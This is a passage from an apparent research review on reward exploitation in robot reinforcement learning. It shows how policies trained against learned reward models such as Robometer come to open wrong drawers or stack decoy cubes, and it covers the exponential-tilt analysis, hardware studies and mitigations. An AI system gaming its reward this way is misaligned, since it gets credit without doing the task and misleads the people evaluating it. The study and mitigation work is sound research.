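The most detailed evidence comes from the drawer and stacking experiments, in which Luo and colleagues optimized policies against frozen reward models and counted the policies' behaviors.

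### Right and wrong drawers opened more often together

The drawer policy was a *diffusion policy*, which produces each movement by removing noise from a random starting point in several steps. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned all 252 million parameters of the network that removes the noise, using 5,040 simulated episodes per run. They tested the starting policy and every final policy on the same 512 episodes. An episode counted as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the upper drawer, which started partly open, opened more than 20 millimeters further. As a control, they repeated the training with a reward based on how far the middle drawer actually opened.

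The starting policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of episodes and committed a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. Training changed these rates as follows, in percentage points.

| Training reward | Runs | Correct drawer | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer, success score at the end | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
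| True opening of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All 11 runs with a learned reward increased wrong-object failures. The success rate does not fully reflect the problem, because an episode that also opens the upper drawer can still count as a success. After three more runs per reward, Robometer had raised success by an average of 10.0 points, 5.1 of which came from episodes that opened both drawers.

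An engineer who checked Robometer beforehand would probably have trusted it. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy's episodes, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure is a wrong-object failure, that drops to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure is high because 352 of the 424 failures were of other kinds, mostly attempts that made little progress, which are easy to recognize.

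Luo and colleagues found the cause by rescoring the same videos under different instructions. With the instruction "pick up the cup", scores fell below 0.02 whichever drawer the robot had opened, so Robometer does respond to the kind of task. But with "open the top drawer", videos of the robot opening the middle drawer averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.60 average for videos of it opening the top one. Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, trained it to assign no progress to a video paired with another task's instruction. A model may learn to do that without checking which of several drawers the instruction means.

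### The exponential tilt

A short calculation explains why both outcomes grew. Let r(τ) be the score of an execution τ and π₀(τ) its probability under the starting policy. Training with a KL penalty of strength β looks for the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)].

The probabilities must add up to one. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one execution to another can't improve the total, so r(τ) − β log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] must be the same for every execution. Solving for π gives

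π(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the *exponential tilt*: the new policy is the old one with high-scoring executions weighted up. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π₀ as a prior belief and exp(r/β) as evidence that updates it. An execution that the starting policy never produces has a prior of zero and stays at zero, however well it would score.

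Now group the executions by outcome. Suppose outcome c has a starting share p(c) and an average score r̄(c), and all executions together average r̄. When the penalty is strong, so that optimization is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the share of outcome c changes by about

p(c) · [r̄(c) − r̄] / β.

An outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds the average score of the alternatives, even if it scores no higher than success. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models that learn to agree with a user's false beliefs.

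The table below gives the numbers for the drawer policy under Robometer. The last column uses β = 1, and a different β would scale all three changes equally.

| Outcome | Starting share | Average score | Score minus 0.32, the overall average | Change in share, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drawer | 17.2% | 0.64 | +0.32 | +5.5 |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | +0.29 | +4.1 |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | −0.14 | −9.6 |

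Robometer scored correct openings slightly higher than wrong-object openings, but it scored both far above the other failures, which made up most of the policy's behavior. Training therefore turned those other failures into a mixture of correct and wrong-object openings. By this estimate, each point of added success comes with roughly three quarters of a point of added wrong-object failures.

Luo and colleagues made a more exact comparison by reweighting the 512 recorded executions until their average score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. Over eight training runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The reweighting may have underestimated the wrong-object failures because it can only change the frequency of what the starting policy already did, while training also creates new behavior.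 The training algorithm, PPO, also doesn't solve the penalized problem exactly.

The same formula supports premise 1 for rare exploits. As Shapira and colleagues point out, the change scales with p(1 − p), where p is the behavior's starting rate. A failure with the same score advantage but a starting rate of one in 10,000 would grow by only about 0.003 points, compared with 4.1 points for the wrong-object failures.

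#### A different reward with the same budget

If wrong openings become more common because of the score they receive, removing that score should stop the increase. After each episode, Luo and colleagues restored the simulator's saved states, moved the two drawers not named in the instruction back to their starting positions, rendered the eight frames again and scored them with the unchanged Robometer. Wrong-object failures then scored 0.19 on average, below the overall average of 0.27. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the true opening.

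Training used 5,040 episodes, the same starting policy and the same algorithm under both versions of the reward, so the sample budget can't explain why the failure grew under only one of them. The repair needs a simulator because nobody can rerun the video of a physical episode with one drawer pushed back in. A cruder rule that gave no reward whenever another drawer moved more than a millimeter cut successes from 88 to 25 in 512 episodes, because nearly all correct openings also nudged a neighboring drawer.

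### Predicting the failure in a stacking task

In a second task, the robot had to place a bright red target cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy usually meant missing a chance to stack the target. Wrong stacks therefore competed with correct stacks rather than with all executions, and the tilt predicts that wrong stacks become more common only if they score higher than correct ones.

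Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted the result for three arrangements. The reward model, Robometer, gave stacks higher scores when the cube came from the second position, whichever of the two similar red cubes stood there. With the decoy in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the researchers expected wrong stacks to become more common. Training on Robometer raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on true success eliminated them. When the two cubes swapped places, Robometer scored correct stacks higher, and training on it eliminated wrong stacks. Training on Robometer also eliminated them, as predicted, when the near-red decoy was mixed with a blue one during training.

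These experiments show that an exploit's initial frequency and its score relative to the alternatives can predict whether it will spread. They don't measure how common such exploits are in robot policies when reinforcement learning begins. The upper drawer was already partly open, which made it easier to pull, and half of the 48 stacking demonstrations placed the decoy on the block. A policy trained on cleaner demonstrations might rarely touch the wrong object.

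### When success starts to fall

The weak-optimization formula compares average scores under the starting policy, but these averages change during training. At any strength of optimization, an outcome keeps becoming more common only while its score exceeds the current overall average. Once most of the low-scoring failures are gone, success may no longer score above that average.

A second starting policy, which already had some training on both reward models, began with 23.0% successes and 16.6% wrong-object failures. Their average scores were 0.63 and 0.70, both above the overall average of 0.34, so both outcomes should become more common at first. If every execution scored exactly its outcome's average, lowering β to about 0.17 would bring success to its peak of about 45% and wrong-object failures to 48%. Below that β, the overall average would exceed 0.63, so success would decline while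 wrong-object failures kept growing. The same reward model can therefore produce both an exploit hidden by rising success and the familiar overoptimization curve.

In 5,040 episodes, full fine-tuning of this policy reached only the early part of that path. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures rose by 3.8. Success fell when Luo and colleagues trained much less of the policy. They froze the diffusion network and trained a *selector*, which chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the network to turn into movement. These are the combined results of five drawer runs, out of 224 test episodes:

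| Selector | Correct drawer | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43 | 41 |
| Trained on Robometer | 15 | 187 |
| Trained on the true opening | 173 | 10 |

Some noise sequences reliably opened the wrong drawer and scored very well, so the selector only had to choose them more often. The tilt predicts the same switch from success to wrong-object failures. The outcome depended on the task and reward. Of 20 selector runs across both tasks and two reward models, 11 clearly increased wrong-object failures.

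### The same policies on a physical arm

Luo and colleagues built a full-scale copy of the drawer scene to test whether these wrong openings exploited only the simulator. They ran the starting policy and three final policies per reward on a Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row below.

| Policy | Correct drawer | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
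| Trained on the true opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on re-rendered Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Policies trained with Robometer had a wrong-object failure rate 14.2 points higher than policies trained on the true opening, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The trials show that the exploit works on a physical arm. Because all of these policies trained only in simulation, the trials don't show that a robot would learn the exploit in 100 episodes of practice on the arm.

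The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of its trials. At that rate, a robot would do so about eight times in its first 100 episodes, which would give training plenty of examples to reinforce. Robometer's scoring was also worse on the real videos than in simulation. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, successes only 0.34, and all trials together 0.10. Under the weak-optimization formula, these figures imply that wrong-object failures should initially grow about 1.6 times as fast as successes. The estimate rests on only ten wrong openings and 13 correct ones, but it gives no reason to expect real camera images to protect against reward exploitation.

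### Which real failures reward models credit

The drawer is one scene, so we also need to know how often reward models credit failures by other physical robots. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared how three reward models and human evaluators ranked pairs of real executions for each task in RoboArena, a project that runs pre-trained policies at several sites. The models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs for picking and placing objects, but only 52–62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50%.

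Many of the errors came from rewarding failures that looked like progress. In one video from the researchers' laboratory, a robot lifted a lid and carried it toward the table but knocked it into a bowl that the instruction had told it to avoid. All three models gave the attempt high rewards. In another, the robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some outside the plate, but two of the models' scores kept rising. These failures were already in the recordings, so no policy had to search for them.

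Tian and colleagues attribute the errors to a lack of failed executions in training data. When they showed one of the models, a prompted version of GPT-5, videos of real failures with written descriptions, agreement on simple tasks rose by about 8%. Descriptions alone helped little. On pouring and tool use, agreement rose only when the examples also showed how the reward should change over time, and the gain was about 10%.

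Results from a larger test, RRM-Bench-1K, are less uniform. Liang and colleagues published it with their survey of robotic reward models and used it to test 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies. One part of the test contains 34 failed executions in which the robot made the right motion without the required effect, or broke a constraint such as the object or destination named in the instruction. Liang and colleagues counted *false credit* when an evaluator's final score for a failure reached the median final score of completed executions of the same task.

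| Evaluator | Failures given false credit |
|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% |
| Robometer | 9% |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% |
| TOPReward | 56% |
| VLAC-8B | 72% |

Some reward models already score more than half of these plausible-looking failures like successes. Robometer does so for only 9%, or three videos, but that figure is an average over many tasks, and a reward model with a low average can still accept nearly every failure of one kind in a particular scene. In the selector experiments on the drawer, Robometer's published success threshold accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of correct openings.

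Wrong placements were particularly hard to detect during an episode. Each specialized reward model lowered its score in at most half of these cases. General-purpose models detected drops and failed releases much more often. Liang and colleagues explain that, unlike a drop, which looks like a setback, a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model compares the destination with the instruction.

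The benchmark also provides some support for premise 1. Of 1,702 recorded moments when the true state of a task got worse, 704 followed a drop or failed release, but only 54 followed a wrong placement and 15 followed an action that didn't have its intended effect. The failures that reward models find hardest may therefore be fairly uncommon in ordinary robot behavior, though an uncommon failure can still occur several times in 100 episodes.

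### How much a small budget limits the growth

A common exploit may still have too little time to grow in 100 episodes. Luo and colleagues tested the second starting policy at four points during Robometer training, which allows a rough check of this. The figures are averages over five runs, and the KL divergence is per decision.

| Episodes | KL divergence, in nats | Correct drawer | Wrong-object failures |
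|---|---|---|---|
| 1,260 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 2,520 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 3,780 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 5,040 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

After 1,260 episodes, a large budget for a physical robot, the rate of wrong-object failures had risen by less than one percentage point, well within sampling error. Linear interpolation puts the rise at 100 episodes below a tenth of a point. The algorithm collects 126 episodes before its first update, so 100 episodes would not have changed the policy at all. The reply is therefore correct for this training method.

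But the policy had hardly learned the task by then either, so nobody would run this method on a robot for only 100 episodes. Engineers choose methods that learn quickly for real robots. With RoboReward as the reward, Luo and colleagues needed 5,040 simulated episodes for a gain of 5.9 points, while Lee and colleagues' WidowX arm went from 10% to 80% on its own drawer task in roughly a hundred episodes. The weak-optimization formula doesn't include the number of episodes. In it, the growth of exploits and the growth of success both depend on how far training shifts the policy toward high scores. If a faster method started from the first drawer policy and gained ten points of success under Robometer, the formula would predict an increase of about seven points in wrong-object failures, whether training took 100 episodes or 5,000.

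The selectors learn faster, and their five Robometer runs used at most about 900 episodes each on average, which is within the range of hardware experiments. After training, the selectors opened the wrong drawer in more than 80% of tests. Like DSRL, they learn only which noise to give a frozen policy. DSRL chooses new noise throughout an episode, whereas the drawer selector chose one of 24 noise sequences once at the start, an easier problem that probably needs fewer episodes. The results still suggest that several hundred episodes can be enough for an already common exploit to become the usual behavior.

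Training on stored executions can make a policy repeat an existing exploit more often, even without new episodes. To prepare the second starting policy, Luo and colleagues trained it for 600 steps on recorded behavior weighted by Robometer's score. Wrong-object failures rose from 1 in 32 tests to 7 in 32, though with so few tests the increase is hard to distinguish from chance.

A small budget limits a common exploit mainly by limiting how much the policy learns. It protects against the exploit when training stops early with modest gains, but much less when an efficient algorithm improves the policy a lot in a hundred episodes. It also can't remove the wrong openings that the policy already made before training.

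An engineer can measure this risk before training by running the starting policy, labeling the outcomes and comparing the average score of each kind of failure with that of competing executions. Luo and colleagues used this check on nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward and correctly predicted all nine results, seven of them before training. Each check took between 120 and 512 executions, more than some robots collect in a whole training run. A large gap may show up with fewer executions. On the Franka, ten wrong-object failures were enough to establish with 95% confidence that their average score was between 0.31 and 0.67 above the mean of all trials.

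## Other reasons exploitation on hardware can look mild

Physical robots do collect few episodes. But even if learned rewards do less damage on robots than in simulation, the number of episodes may not be the reason. Hardware experiments also tend to use different training methods, different rewards and a person standing by, and any of these could limit exploitation however many episodes the robot collects. Their evaluations are also often so small that they could miss exploitation.

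### Steering a frozen policy

Three of the four hardware studies compared earlier used DSRL, which freezes the starting policy and trains a smaller one to choose its input noise. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and also restricted the noise. Each component must stay within a fixed limit, usually somewhere from ±1 to ±3, because the frozen network may behave unreliably on values it rarely saw in training. For the simulated version of π0, which plans 50 movements at a time, the smaller policy chooses 32 numbers that are repeated for all 50 movements, instead of choosing 1,600.

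Even a million episodes of DSRL couldn't teach a robot to block its camera if no sequence of allowed noise makes the frozen policy move the robot into that position. The same limit can also restrict useful learning. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that a starting policy trained on very narrow data may offer too few options for DSRL to improve it.

The restriction also helps explain why the method needs so little data. On a Franka arm that had to put a cube in a bowl, DSRL raised success from 2 in 10 trials to 9 in 10 after about 40 episodes. Small budgets and tightly constrained policies therefore tend to occur together on hardware, so comparing hardware runs with ordinary simulated training can't separate their effects.

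The constraint does not prevent exploits the policy already commits, as the selectors in the drawer study showed. Whether those exploits became more common depended heavily on the reward. When Luo and colleagues trained selectors on the drawer task, wrong-object failures clearly increased in all five runs with Robometer but in none of the six with LIV, a model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction. In the stacking task with a blue decoy cube, these failures increased in all four LIV runs.

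### Demonstrations in every training batch

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduced RLPD, which fills half of every training batch with earlier data such as demonstrations. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training physical robots, uses RLPD, and so did the lid-placing experiment by Gumbsch and colleagues.

Demonstrations with correct rewards dilute the reward model's mistakes. If half of a batch is demonstrations and 20% of the new data has a wrongly high reward, only 10% of the batch does. The demonstrations also teach the policy that doing the task earns reward, which should make it less likely to adopt an exploit. In Prime Intellect's language-model experiments, exploits spread faster when the model could earn little reward any other way.

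But dilution may only delay exploitation. RLPD trains a *critic*, a network that estimates future reward, to match

r + γQ(s′, a′)

for each recorded action. Here r is the reward just received, γ discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the critic's estimate for the next situation and action. If the reward model wrongly passes a failure, r is still 1 for that action, however many demonstrations fill the rest of the batch. The critic sees the mistake less often but learns the same value from it. RLPD also makes many updates per robot step, so the delay may be short. Ball and colleagues stress that nothing in the method explicitly keeps the policy close to the demonstrations.

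RLPD gives stronger protection against errors in the critic, which can greatly overestimate the value of actions the robot has never tried. It normalizes the signals inside the critic so that no estimate can exceed the size of the final layer's weights. A robot that acts on the critic's overestimates may repeat a useless movement and seem to be exploiting its reward, even though the reward model never scored that movement highly. Preventing this could make hardware training look better without making the reward model any harder to exploit.

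Some runs may show no exploitation because the policy didn't learn. On the cube task, Wagenmaker and colleagues also tried RLPD with ten demonstrations, and it failed all ten trials. Adding human corrections improved the behavior but still produced no successes.

### A person ready to take over

In HIL-SERL, an operator watches the robot train and takes control with a 3D mouse when it is heading for a state it can't recover from or is stuck repeating something that doesn't work. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that ran the drawer study, describe the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. The system adds each correction to both the demonstrations and the robot's own data. Operators intervene often at first and less as the policy improves.

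Many exploits would look like a stuck robot to an operator. An operator who sees the gripper reach for the wrong drawer can take over before the reward model scores the episode, which prevents a false positive and adds an example of the right behavior. Suppose the policy would open the wrong drawer in 14% of episodes and the operator stops nine out of ten of those attempts. In 100 episodes, the policy would then complete the exploit about once or twice instead of 14 times. Cutting the budget to ten episodes would give the same protection, but the policy would get less practice. Intervention works only for exploits that the operator can recognize in time.

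Newer systems combine several constraints. *Res-HIL* (2026) freezes a policy trained on demonstrations, learns only small corrections to its movements, and uses the timing of human interventions to shape the reward, so the operator's judgment is part of what the robot optimizes. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts each of its five tasks with 20 demonstrations and adds human corrections during training. It tests the final policies without human help, so the operator can't hide their failures in those tests. However, the operator's corrections during training may have kept the policies from learning exploits.

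### Rewards with fewer mistakes to exploit

Exploitation can also look mild because an experiment doesn't use a learned reward. The DSRL experiments on the cube, toaster and other physical tasks used a reward of 1 for true success and 0 otherwise, and Wagenmaker and colleagues leave automating the reward to future work. Their results show how fast a robot can learn but are no evidence that learned rewards are safe at small sample budgets.

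HIL-SERL used a learned visual reward for most of its tasks, and its policies reached 100% success on all of them, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. That is probably the best result for a learned reward on hardware. But each reward was a classifier trained for a single task, typically on about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, and the team added more examples when the classifier made mistakes. Its training data therefore included failures at that task, from the same cameras, before the policy began to train.

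In the drawer study, Luo and colleagues fitted a similar classifier, called a verifier, to 384 simulated episodes with correct labels. Many of these episodes came from policies that had already trained on a learned reward. The verifier gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.05, below the overall average of 0.12. Luo and colleagues then trained the second starting policy for 5,040 episodes per run.

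| Training reward | Correct drawer | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 points | +3.8 points |
| Verifier | +15.8 points | −1.2 points |

The verifier prevented any clear increase in exploitation, even over about fifty times the number of episodes that many hardware runs collect. Exploitation in a hardware study with a good task-specific classifier could therefore look mild because of the classifier rather than the small sample budget.

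General-purpose reward models may also score real images more accurately than simulated ones, because much of their training data comes from physical robots. Liang and colleagues also trained Robometer on failed attempts and on parts of successful videos played backward, so that it would learn to lower its score when a robot undid its progress. On the physical arm, Robometer still scored wrong drawers above right ones.

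Giving the reward only at the end of an episode leaves fewer chances for error, and it seemed to help in the experiments by Gumbsch and colleagues. It made little difference in the drawer study, where wrong-object failures rose by about 11 points whether Robometer scored only the end or every step. Scoring every step can still add a separate incentive to exploit the reward. In the selector experiments, wrong openings triggered Robometer's success test after an average of 236 of 300 steps, and correct ones after 295. With a penalty for each step, opening the wrong drawer would also have been the quicker way to stop the penalties.

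### Less room and less time

Engineers limit what a physical robot can do so that it doesn't break anything. HIL-SERL starts the gripper within a set area, limits how hard the arm can push in tasks that involve contact, and slightly penalizes opening or closing the gripper. Any of these can prevent an exploit that needs a large, forceful or repeated movement.

Hardware episodes can also be short. On the toaster task, DSRL took about 11,000 steps in 80 episodes, or roughly 138 per episode. If the robot carried out π0's movements in full blocks of ten, the steering policy made about 14 decisions per episode, compared with 75 in a simulated drawer episode. An exploit that requires 20 well-chosen actions in a row wouldn't fit in such a short episode, no matter how many episodes the robot had. The effect of these limits would be easy to test by applying them to simulated training. Physical robots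 also have no simulator bugs, so any comparison that includes physics exploits such as box surfing favors hardware.

### What twenty trials can show

Most hardware studies test each policy in 10 to 30 trials. If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

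| Trials | Upper limit after no failures of a given kind | Standard error at a true rate of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 14 points |
| 20 | 14% | 10 points |
| 40 | 7% | 7 points |
| 120 | 2.5% | 4 points |

A policy that opens the wrong drawer in one attempt out of twenty has a 36% chance of never doing so in a 20-trial test.

Increases are even harder to detect. The rise in wrong-object failures on the physical arm, from 8.3% to 24.2%, was measured with 120 trials on each side. With 20 on each side, a difference that large would reach statistical significance about one time in six. In an earlier test, Luo and colleagues ran 40 trials per policy. Wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5% after training on Robometer, but the 95% interval for the change, −5 to +33.5 points, included zero. Detecting a rise from 10% to 25% four times out of five takes about 100 trials per policy, which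 is as many episodes as some robots get for training.

Many papers also report only the success rate, which can rise along with exploitation. The lower the success rate, the more episodes could be exploits that end in failure. At 55%, nearly half of the episodes could be wrong-object failures, and even 9 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 56%. A policy that succeeds every time has no failures, so the HIL-SERL results rule out frequent exploits of this kind. They don't rule out unwanted side effects, such as opening a second drawer along with the right one.

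### Rewards that never reach publication

Researchers may also publish fewer of their failed reward designs from hardware than from simulation. This is conjecture, since nobody appears to have counted how many learned rewards robotics groups try and abandon. A video of a simulated robot exploiting its reward is entertaining and easy to record, whereas the same behavior on a physical arm may end a week of laboratory work with no result to report. Suppose half of all reward designs lead to clear exploitation, and groups publish 20% of those and 80% of the rest. Exploitation would then appear in only a fifth of the published cases.

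Fixing reward errors during development is good practice, but it also makes exploitation look milder. The HIL-SERL team reports collecting more examples when it found errors in a classifier. The final success rates therefore come from repaired rewards, and can't show what would have happened with an unrepaired reward within the same sample budget.

Selection can also make exploitation look more common than it is. A group that introduces a reward model has a reason to report its rivals' mistakes, and the paper that introduced Robometer reported RoboReward's 45 false detections. Studies of exploitation also have to use tasks where it can occur. Published cases are therefore a poor guide to how common exploitation is.

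### Experiments that would separate the causes

Four experiments could show whether the number of episodes is what limits exploitation.

| Experiment | If few episodes are the cause | If something else is |
|---|---|---|
| Run a hardware recipe unchanged in simulation, measure at 100 episodes, then continue to 5,000 | Exploitation is mild at 100 and severe by 5,000 | It is severe at 100, or still mild at 5,000 |
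| Vary the number of episodes and the constraint on the policy independently | It grows with episodes under both tight and loose constraints | It grows only under loose constraints |
| Keep training a robot after its success levels off | The proxy reward keeps rising while exploits spread | The proxy reward and exploits level off too |
| Label the outcome of every training episode independently | False positives are still becoming more common among failures when training stops | Their share stays the same throughout |

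Severe exploitation after 100 simulated episodes would suggest that something about simulation itself, such as unfamiliar images, was the cause. If exploitation stayed mild after 5,000 episodes, the training recipe or the reward would be a more likely explanation. The experiment looks practical because Wagenmaker and colleagues already used DSRL to raise π0's success on a simulated task from about 20% to nearly 100% in about 10,000 steps, roughly as many as their robot took on the toaster task. They used the true reward, so someone would still need to do a run with a learned one.

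The closest existing test is the series of checkpoints in the drawer study, though its first measurement came after 1,260 episodes and it used a slow algorithm. In that study, more episodes made exploitation worse only when the reward favored it. With Robometer's score alone as the reward, wrong-object failures had grown at every checkpoint. Luo and colleagues also tested Robometer's score multiplied by the verifier's at the same checkpoints. With this combined reward, wrong-object failures were 0.4 points below their starting rate after 1,260 episodes and 0.6 points below it after 5,040, while the gain in success rose from 3.2 to 15.5 points.

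Varying the constraint is harder because it also changes how fast the policy learns. One could compare DSRL with a method that updates the whole policy, such as the one in *OGPO* (2026), both after the same number of episodes and after the same gain in success. The drawer study again comes close to this comparison, and its result doesn't fit a simple explanation based on either budget or constraint. Wrong-object failures rose from 17% to 20% with full training on Robometer, but from 18% to 83% with the far more constrained selectors, in less than a fifth as many episodes. The selectors had moved only about 2 nats from their starting point, while the fully trained policies had moved about 2 nats at every decision, or some 160 over an episode. A tight constraint can speed up exploitation if one of the few remaining choices is an exploit.

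No published hardware run with a learned reward appears to continue well past the point where success levels off. HIL-SERL trains until the policy converges, and Yang and colleagues' robots were still improving under most rewards at 90 episodes. At the pace of the cable-routing session in *Mulligan*, another 1,000 episodes would take about 26 hours. *USER* (Zang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that could help, since it saves data through interruptions and accepts rewards from rules, people or learned models. A laboratory could use it to change the reward source while keeping the rest of the setup the same.

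Labeling every episode would take the least extra work, because a person often resets the scene anyway and could record whether the robot succeeded, handled the wrong object or failed in some other way. Even one run of 100 episodes might be enough to detect a change. If 75 episodes fail and the share of failures that the reward model marks as successes rises from 10% in the first half to 30% in the second, the increase is a little over two standard errors. Liang and colleagues already counted RoboReward's false detections on the bowl task, so knowing when each one occurred would be enough to show whether they became more common as the robot practiced.

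## What changes when robots collect more data

If a shortage of episodes keeps robots from exploiting learned rewards, that protection should weaken as laboratories run more robots for longer. Some laboratories already collect more episodes in a day than most hardware studies collect in total. The effect on exploitation depends on what those recordings contain and who uses them. More data can mean more demonstrations, more practice by the policy or more labeled failures, and each affects exploitation differently.

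### Demonstrations, practice and labeled failures

No number of extra demonstrations adds to the policy's search for high-scoring failures, because a person performs them and no reward model scores them. They do change the starting policy, and therefore how often it commits an exploit before reinforcement learning begins. Adapting to a new task can also take few demonstrations. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of robot policies that follow instructions, mentions several methods that need only about 50.

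The policy being trained generates practice episodes, and the reward scores each one. These episodes increase N in the discovery formula and give training more chances to reinforce whatever scores well. Step 5 of the argument, that protection lasts only while episodes are scarce, refers to practice episodes.

Labeled failures improve the reward model. If the robot opens the wrong drawer during practice and the reward model scores the episode as a success, the episode strengthens the exploit. But the same episode helps remove the exploit if a person labels the recording as a failure and engineers retrain the reward model on it.

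Most reward models are trained on few real failures. In their survey, Liang and colleagues find that these models learn mainly from successful demonstrations and from artificial failures made out of them, for example by playing a video backward, cutting it short or pairing it with another instruction. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to treat later frames as showing more progress, using 11 frames from each successful or demonstration episode drawn from 24 datasets. More recordings of this kind can't teach the model what a wrong placement looks like, because every placement in them is correct. On physical robots, Wu and colleagues used the scores only to weight recorded actions for imitation, so no policy searched for actions that would raise them.

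### Physical searches with large budgets

Experiments in evolving electronic circuits show that physical hardware doesn't prevent exploitation. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a programmable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one (*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). The algorithm scored each candidate's output on the real chip and bred new candidates from the best, with 50 candidates per generation for about 5,000 generations. The final circuit worked without a clock. It also depended on some cells that had no wired path to its output, so it apparently used electrical effects that a digital simulator would leave out.

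Thompson's circuit exploited the physics of the chip but not the reward, because it did its task. Bird and Layzell report a clearer case of reward exploitation in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own repeating signal. One evolved circuit instead picked up radio waves from a nearby computer and amplified them. The score measured the output signal, which looked the same whether the circuit had generated or received it.

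Thompson's search needed about 250,000 evaluations, which was practical because each took only a few seconds. At the pace of the cable-routing session in *Mulligan*, one robot arm would take about nine months to complete as many episodes. Thompson's circuits are therefore evidence that a long enough physical search can find strange solutions, but they don't show how likely a robot is to find one.

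#### Half a million grasps

Some real-robot experiments have also had sample budgets of this size. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) trained a grasping policy on 580,000 attempts that seven robot arms made over four months, plus about 28,000 that the policy made as it trained. An exploit with a one in 10,000 chance per attempt would have occurred about 60 times.

The reward came from comparing two pictures of the bin. After each attempt, the arm moved out of view and a camera took the first picture. The robot then tried to drop whatever it was holding into the bin, and the camera took the second. If the pictures differed enough, the attempt counted as a success. Without holding an object, the robot could earn the reward only by leaving something moving in the bin between the pictures, such as a rolling ball.

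The test is harder to exploit than a score based on how a grasp looks. For example, the robot sometimes lifted a toy octopus by a tentacle and ended the episode, but the toy slipped out as the arm continued to rise. The test marked these attempts as failures, but a reward model that scored the scene when the robot ended the episode might have passed them.

The final policy succeeded in 96% of 714 test grasps. Kalashnikov and colleagues reviewed the 28 grasps graded as failures and found that three were really successes. To find exploitation, someone would have to review the grasps graded as successes instead. A separate test gives some reassurance, because fooling the camera wouldn't empty a bin. The robot moved each object it grasped to another basket, and in two of five runs it cleared all 28 objects from the bin within 30 attempts.

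Training only on the 580,000 stored grasps gave 87% success, and adding 28,000 fresh grasps raised it to 96%. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that the fresh grasps quickly corrected the critic where it had rated actions too highly. New attempts can correct the critic because each one yields a reward to compare with the critic's estimate. They can't correct the reward model, because if it scores a failed attempt as a success, repeating that attempt reinforces the error.

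#### Learned success detectors

*MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) extended the grasping system to 12 tasks on seven robots. The tasks included placing food on a plate and covering objects. A learned success detector replaced the drop test and estimated from the last image of an episode whether the robot had completed each task. The team trained the detector on examples of the desired outcomes and on earlier episodes. New episodes gave the policy more practice, but the team could also use them to improve the detector.

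The system also reused some episodes to train related tasks. If a robot practiced putting an object on a plate, the detector could also score that episode for putting the object in a bowl, so counting episodes would underestimate the number of scores the policy received. Kalashnikov and colleagues limited this reuse to similar tasks because too many unrelated failures hurt learning.

They also kept the ratio of successes to failures constant in each training batch, which can give false positives more weight. Suppose a detector marks 1% of the episodes for a hard task as successes, and half of those are failures. False positives make up 0.5% of the data, but if half of each batch must be successes, they make up 25% of each batch. Balancing the batches helps a policy learn from rare successes, but it can also make a rare exploit spread faster.

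Google's waste-sorting robots worked at a similar scale in a less controlled setting. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog et al., 2023) describes a fleet that sorted misplaced trash into recycling, compost and landfill bins. The fleet collected about 540,000 trials in practice rooms and another 32,500 in office buildings. With that many trials, the sample budget was too large to keep the robots from finding an exploit. But the true outcome is easy to check, because an item in the wrong bin stays there and can be inspected later.

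### Fleets in 2025 and 2026

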